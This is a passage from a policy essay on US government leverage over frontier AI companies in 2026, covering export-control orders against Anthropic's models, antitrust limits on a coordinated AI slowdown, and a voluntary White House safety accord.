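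The government can make a case for keeping its tests of cyberattack skills secret. If it published them, developers could train models to score well on them, and attackers would learn what officials fear most. That argument does not apply to the definition of a covered model or the procedure for choosing partners.

The government has also become less open about its testing. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the White House had asked the unit's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Around the same time, the White House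 refused to give key documents about the framework to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a public records lawsuit (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

### Is this licensing?

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it acts and faces a penalty for acting without it. Anthropic was under such a system in June. Lutnick imposed a licence requirement backed by criminal penalties, and when he lifted it, he wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

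OpenAI's case is less clear. When Axios reported in July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "[n]o such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is legally correct, since no statute or order required OpenAI to wait.

But OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and the administration has since made the threat explicit. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that developers now knew about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if its maker skips the voluntary review. The official who told Axios that other models were not yet a threat added that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. *The Many Open Questions About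 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) therefore treats the arrangement as licensing in practice.

Conner's description is more accurate than the White House's for the few companies with the strongest closed models, but it does not fit developers of weaker or open models, which the framework leaves out. The arrangement also gives companies less protection than an ordinary licensing system would. Companies that volunteer for this review cannot count on being able to read the criteria, get a decision by a deadline or appeal against a refusal, all of which applicants for a normal licence can usually do.

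### Legal objections to the June order

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the main objection, which is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. The regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer and never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

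The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner as a deemed export.

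*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, including some tools for cyberattacks, so a model's answer that helps someone build such a tool might be an export. This would justify controls on dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted the whole model. To defend the wider restriction, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which was what the two sides disputed.

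The regulation that Lutnick cited also fits his order poorly. It concerns military intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order applied to the citizens of every American ally. He also cited a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked him whether he had followed that law's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said that an "is informed" letter did not require their review.

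The order's legal basis was weakest for ordinary users, who were the reason the whole service had to close, and probably strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

### Why neither company sued

Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon shows that it was willing to go to court. But negotiation ended the export controls in 18 days, while its first injunction in the Pentagon dispute took 27 days.

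A lawsuit would also have been harder to win than the weak legal basis suggests. The export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge agencies that act arbitrarily or skip required steps. Anthropic would have had to argue that Lutnick had no authority at all or had violated the Constitution, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. Even if Anthropic had won, officials could have sent a new letter with a better explanation. In the model's terms, going to court would have lowered p less than it did in the Pentagon case.

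Anthropic also had more to lose from a long fight. It had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to go public. Investors would have wanted to know whether it could sell its best product. The company also needed the government's goodwill for future models, since it releases a new one every few months.

OpenAI had no order to challenge in court because it had received only a request and had agreed to it. That would be true even if OpenAI agreed only because it feared an order.

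Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic whose software team in Canada lost access to its models, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order struck down, calling the damage to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). Anthropic did not join the case. According to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*, it responded by pointing to an earlier statement in which it thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and the government could then argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

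### Putting the power in a statute

Anthropic objected to how the government had stopped Fable, but not to the government having the power to stop a model. Days before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, provided the law guarded against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Proposals in Congress differ mainly on who would hold this power and what they would have to prove to use it.

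The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein treats the bill as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use. The bill would remove much of the legal doubt about orders like Lutnick's. It would also increase the government's leverage without making it more predictable, unless Congress added standards for using the power.

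The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan told Nolan that AI governance belongs where it can be "seen and questioned, not buried inside the national security apparatus". A civilian agency would probably publish more than the NSA does, but it would still need classified help to judge how well models can carry out cyberattacks, so some of the evidence behind its decisions would remain secret.

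On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state AI laws. Safety advocates criticised the bill as weaker than legislation already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws, calling the wording "not precise enough".

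The government would probably have lost under that test in June, because it would have had to persuade a judge that a jailbreak threatened imminent catastrophe when it yielded only what weaker models could already do. The test might also let a developer release a model whose risks were serious but not provably imminent, and attackers could use it before the government had enough evidence to convince a judge. The bill's effect on the government's leverage also depends on whether Lutnick and his successors could still send "is informed" letters. If they could, companies would have little reason to feel protected by the new court procedure.

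None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any still pending when the current Congress ends in January will lapse. Democrats won both houses in November and will control the committees in the next Congress. Several Democrats, including Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, have already criticised the practice of governing by private letter. Some Republicans share the concern, and two signed the June questions to Lutnick.

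Trump would have to sign any bill, unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override his veto. He turned down a mandatory review in May, and he has little reason to accept limits on a power that has worked for him. New law is therefore more likely to confirm the government's authority than to restrain it, at least while he is president. But committee chairs can issue subpoenas without his approval, and could demand the text of the framework as early as January.

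## How frontier AI companies differ from platforms

Seven of the nine disputes in the table mainly involved platforms or government suppliers, and the last two involved frontier AI companies.

| Case | Demand | Threatened loss | Legal basis | Who could block it | Company's alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid posts, US, 2021 | Remove or demote posts | Antitrust action, weaker legal immunity (both only hinted at) | None stated | Courts | Refuse individual requests | Facebook complied in part |
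| Google antitrust cases, US, since 2020 | End exclusive deals, sell Chrome and AdX | Break-up | Sherman Act | Judges | Litigate | Limits on conduct, no sale, appeals pending |
| EU platform law, since 2022 | Open services to rivals, reduce risks | Fines of 6% to 20% of turnover | DMA and DSA | EU courts, American pressure | Delay products, call on Washington | Most companies made changes; fines stayed low |
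| News payments, Australia and Canada, since 2021 | Pay publishers | Compulsory arbitration | National statutes | Legislators, American pressure | Drop news | Google paid; Meta stopped paying in Australia and blocked news in Canada |
| China's campaign, 2020–23 | End exclusivity, restructure, protect data | Halted listing, fines, removal from app stores | Antitrust, financial and data rules | The Party leadership | Almost none | Companies complied |
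| TikTok, US, 2024–26 | Sell the American business | Loss of app stores and hosting | 2024 statute | Supreme Court, president, China | Leave the US | Joint venture, with ByteDance keeping 19.9% |
| Federal AI purchasing, US, since 2025 | Neutral models, broad usage rights | Lost contracts | Procurement rules | Courts, the agencies themselves | Sell to other customers | Government softened its terms |
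| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Permit any lawful use | Exclusion, boycott by contractors | Two supply chain laws | Federal courts | Rely on other customers, sue | Anthropic refused; only the Pentagon exclusion survives |
| New AI models, US, 2026 | Withdraw Fable 5, limit GPT-5.6 | Shutdown of the newest models | Export control law | Courts, in theory | Sue, or negotiate | Both companies complied |

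### When companies gave way

Companies usually gave way when they would suffer the loss before a court could intervene. Chinese regulators stopped Ant's share sale two days before its listing, and Anthropic shut down two models within five hours of receiving a letter. Google faced a much larger loss, but it had years to argue against a break-up and has not had to sell anything.

Companies also yielded when they had no other option. Alibaba had no alternative to the Chinese market, whereas Meta could drop news in Canada and ByteDance could rely on China to delay a sale.

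How much a company had to give up to comply also mattered. Facebook could change its rules on vaccine posts without giving up much, while Anthropic refused a contract term that it thought would defeat the company's purpose. Threats worked better when governments could carry them out without hurting themselves. The US government did not enforce the TikTok law for a year, partly because the app was so popular.

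Nine cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. They also leave out companies that gave in privately, so companies probably comply more often than the table suggests.

### Chips, power, permits and money

A frontier AI company can relocate to fewer places than a platform can because it needs more physical equipment. Most developers train their models on Nvidia's chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Trump's 25% tariff on certain AI chips exempts those meant for American data centres. If he withdrew the exemption, a developer buying $10 billion of such chips would owe $2.5 billion.

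An AI developer that moved abroad would still be subject to American leverage, because US export controls would apply to the chips it used there. For example, OpenAI plans to use a large data centre campus that the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi. G42 needs American licences for the chips, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed it to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced models.

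States and towns have more say over power and building permits. State regulators and utilities set most of the terms on which data centres get electricity. Data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that they would use 6.7% to 12% by 2028. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $98 billion of American data centre projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

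This opposition has already won promises. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump said AI executives had agreed to give local schools more money or help lower energy costs. A town has little formal power over OpenAI, but it can cause an expensive delay. If a company owns $10 billion of chips that lose their value over five years, every month they sit unused costs it about $170 million.

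Of the things OpenAI and Anthropic depend on, outside capital most separates them from Google and Meta, which can pay for much of their AI work out of advertising revenue. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in late September 2026, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

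An American company can't sell shares to the public until its registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, takes effect. The regulator judges whether the company has told investors enough, so it has much less discretion than the officials who stopped Ant's listing. But the company has to disclose a serious dispute with the government as a risk, and that may scare investors away even if the regulator does nothing.

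### Few companies, broad security laws

Frontier AI companies differ from large platforms more in how much they depend on one another than in how few they are. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply its computing power, and Nvidia sells chips to almost all of the AI companies. Officials can therefore learn about one company from another, as they did when Amazon told them about the flaw in Fable's safeguards. Having few companies also makes informal pressure easier, and the heads of the leading American ones were few enough to sit at one lunch table with Trump in September. But large platforms are few as well, and the EU has designated only seven gatekeepers.

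Security law lets officials act faster against AI models than against social networks. The First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to carry, but courts have not settled how far it protects a model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. The paper discusses Bernstein v. Department of State, a 1990s case in which the developer of an encryption program challenged the requirement to get an export licence before publishing it. The trial judge treated his source code as speech, but the case left no binding precedent. Weights are also harder to defend as speech because they are numbers that no person can read as an argument.

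Mark and Scher think that a general system of government approval for new models would need an act of Congress, because courts expect Congress to decide major questions itself. Lutnick avoided this problem in June by using an existing law against one company. The government therefore has the most power when it acts against a named model at short notice, which is also when the company is least protected from an arbitrary decision.

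### What Washington would lose

The government needs some of these companies' products for its own work. In October 2026, eight months after the Pentagon's ban on Claude, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement. The military was using OpenAI's models more but was reportedly struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. Toh and Mullins contrasted this dependence with the Second World War, when government planners set prices and decided who got scarce materials. The government has since given up much of its ability to develop such technology itself.

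The government's need for AI protects AI companies as a group more than any one of them. The Pentagon accepted a difficult transition to punish Anthropic, but it could do so only because OpenAI and Google were willing to sell, and it could not have excluded all three.

The industry's economic weight also protects AI companies as a group. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) tied roughly 40% of the American stock market to expectations about AI. A government that damaged confidence in the whole industry would hurt millions of voters' savings, but shutting down one company's model might even raise its competitors' share prices.

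AI companies and their leaders also spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation, raised $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a group supporting Trump. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who support AI safety rules.

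These sums may buy access, but the White House still asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 less than a year after Brockman's donation. The donation may explain why OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order, but officials also had different complaints about the two companies. Spending for and against regulation also partly cancels out.

When customers can switch to foreign models, a company is more likely to lose them if its service is shut down, so it has more reason to comply. But Washington also loses influence if those customers switch to Chinese models. After the June order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea "to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, had estimated in January that China was about six months behind.

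Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that Chinese open-weight models would be an attractive backup for some uses. But he did not think any country was close enough in chips and data centres to make the administration hesitate. Most customers who lose one American model can also switch to another, so Washington loses little. Foreign substitutes will restrain the government more if officials restrict several American companies at once, or if China catches up.

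### Antitrust inquiries into AI

Antitrust law has so far threatened AI developers much less than it has platforms. AI developers compete hard with one another, so an agency would struggle to prove that OpenAI or Anthropic has a monopoly.

Regulators first examined partnerships between AI developers and the large companies that fund them. In January 2024 the FTC demanded information about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. A year later, an FTC staff report warned that such deals could make developers dependent on their investors' cloud services and give investors sensitive information. The report did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

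Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the same partnerships as possible mergers. In 2024 it decided that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic did not qualify for investigation. In March 2025, after 15 months, it concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. In 2024 the European Commission had reached a similar view of Microsoft's stake. A company can therefore invest billions of dollars in a developer without a regulator's approval, as long as it does not gain control.

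Regulators have since paid more attention to chips and to the services through which people get AI models. In December 2025, the Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta was shutting rival chatbots out of WhatsApp. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes two American inquiries. The FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to other chipmakers while competing with them in data centres. The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open models, would tie those developers to Nvidia's chips.

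The Commission is also examining Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open to other companies' chips. It would not normally review the purchase, because Hugging Face's annual revenue is only about $150 million, and a review usually requires at least two of the merging companies to have more than €250 million each in EU revenue. Nvidia is already challenging the Commission's review of an earlier small purchase, that of the Israeli company Run:ai, and Bologa expected a ruling in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to review larger companies' purchases of small AI companies in advance.

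These inquiries give governments more leverage over Nvidia than over the companies that build models, because Nvidia wants to complete a purchase and delay hurts it. OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable deal to protect, but in 2026 they wanted to cooperate with each other.

### The request to slow down together

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Many of those who want a slowdown think it is impractical for any company to begin one alone. If one developer delays a model for six months and its competitors don't, it loses customers and investors while the danger stays almost the same. An agreement among developers would solve this problem, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act bars agreements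 between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade.

An agreement among competitors to delay products is hard to defend under antitrust law because it limits what customers can buy. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the defense of engineers who had agreed not to compete on price because, they said, cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that companies could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised.

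Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a September essay that companies would need a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief said that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how four consumers used this sequence of statements when they sued the three companies and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September. Without citing any secret documents, the consumers allege that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" an agreement to slow down.

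The plaintiffs argue that subscribers are paying for products that will improve more slowly, as Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They will still have to prove that the companies made an agreement that limits competition. Companies can work together on safety tests without agreeing to delay products, and each company could have decided on its own to slow down.

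Lawyers disagree about how much cooperation antitrust law already permits. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. According to one view in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), existing principles can identify genuine, narrow cooperation, so no exemption is necessary. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were cooperating by sharing information about Chinese attempts to copy their models.

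Companies have little official guidance on cooperating with competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but Just Security points out that the answer often takes months. That is too slow for a company that wants to release a model within weeks.

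### Why an exemption is leverage

A government can gain leverage over a company by offering to remove a loss as well as by threatening to cause one. Suppose a joint pause by AI companies would cost subscribers $1 billion. Under antitrust law, the subscribers could recover triple that, or $3 billion. If the companies saw a 10% chance of losing in court, their expected cost would be $300 million. An antitrust exemption would remove that cost, so a government could demand concessions worth up to the same amount, such as early access to models. It could also make the exemption temporary and threaten not to renew it.

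Congress has more of this leverage than the agencies do. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but they can't stop consumers from suing, and a later administration could take a different view. Only Congress can give full protection. Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy the exemption companies already have for sharing information about cyberattacks. Senators had sought to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Congress had not enacted one when the consumers sued.

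Refusing an antitrust exemption can also help the government, because it discourages suppliers from resisting together. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had agreed to reject the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term together, they might have faced a similar claim. They could have argued that they were protecting the public, not raising prices, but the agreement would still have carried a legal risk. Anthropic avoided that risk by refusing alone.

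The administration has rejected the companies' request to Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. It called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect established companies from competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the companies' sincerity, because they were asking for more safety regulation while seeking permission to limit development among themselves (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

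The charge that the leading companies want a pause to keep out competitors is only partly convincing. If they paused and nobody else did, smaller competitors could catch up. But a pause would save the leaders money and protect their positions relative to one another, and it would become a barrier to competitors if the leaders also persuaded the government to impose costly rules on everyone else. Ferguson's point about the two requests is therefore stronger than the objection to the exemption alone.

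Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the request a ruse, but they still want a structure for safety talks. Congress could reduce the risk of collusion by covering only discussions of tests and dangerous capabilities, with officials present, and excluding prices and release dates. That would help companies share warnings but would not let them agree to pause, which many supporters of a slowdown want most.

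A government order would also avoid the antitrust problem, because if Congress required every developer to wait, the companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other. Companies that want a slowdown therefore have a reason to welcome this kind of government power over them, which platforms have usually fought.

### The White House accord

Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026, 11 days after the consumers sued, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now uses for AI. The accord asks each company that trains frontier models for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

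- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord can't protect those meetings from private antitrust suits because the president can't grant that immunity.

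Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". This threat is weak because Trump had promised earlier the same day never to "stifle" the technology, and the companies gave up little to satisfy it. The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, a bigger sacrifice than anything the accord required.

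The accord could still matter later. A company that has publicly promised an outside audit will find it harder to argue that a law requiring one is impractical. A company that breaks its public promises can also face claims that it misled customers or investors.

### Domination, capture or merger

Some people expect governments to end up controlling frontier AI companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines an extreme version, in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all cognitive areas. This prediction assumes that courts would allow such control or act too late to stop it, that the government could keep the researchers working, and that it would accept the economic damage if they left. The June shutdown supports the first assumption,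 but the Pentagon's trouble replacing Claude suggests that officials could not easily run this technology without its makers.

Others expect the companies to capture the government, so that officials use their powers for the industry's benefit. The Washington Examiner has published an argument that Anthropic wants regulation to keep out smaller competitors. Hanley and Rao also suspect self-interest, but they want more public control, not less. Predicting capture means assuming that the companies want broadly the same things and that officials gain more by pleasing them than by pleasing voters. The accord's light terms fit this view, but the refusal of an antitrust exemption counts against it, as does the fact that OpenAI's president and Anthropic are funding opposing sides in politics.

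Capture could also benefit one company at the expense of the others. A developer with better access to officials might persuade them to restrict a competitor's model and leave its own alone. Such favouritism would be hard to detect because the criteria for reviewing new models are secret.

A third prediction is that the government and the companies will come to want the same things. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and it has arranged to receive part of Nvidia's revenue from chips sold in China. A government has less reason to restrain a company when it profits from the company's sales. The companies also need the government. OpenAI has argued that no private company can replicate the federal government's access to classified intelligence, expertise in weapons of mass destruction or ability to coordinate with other countries.

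This prediction assumes that both sides agree on how fast to go, and that neither tries to take a larger share of the gains. Nvidia comes closest to meeting these conditions, since it and the administration both want American chips to spread. Anthropic is furthest from meeting them. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", and his company has fought the Pentagon in court while asking Congress for stronger powers over AI. The companies' interests may also have merged with those of one administration rather than those of the state. When Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, companies that have grown close to Trump could be investigated because of those ties.
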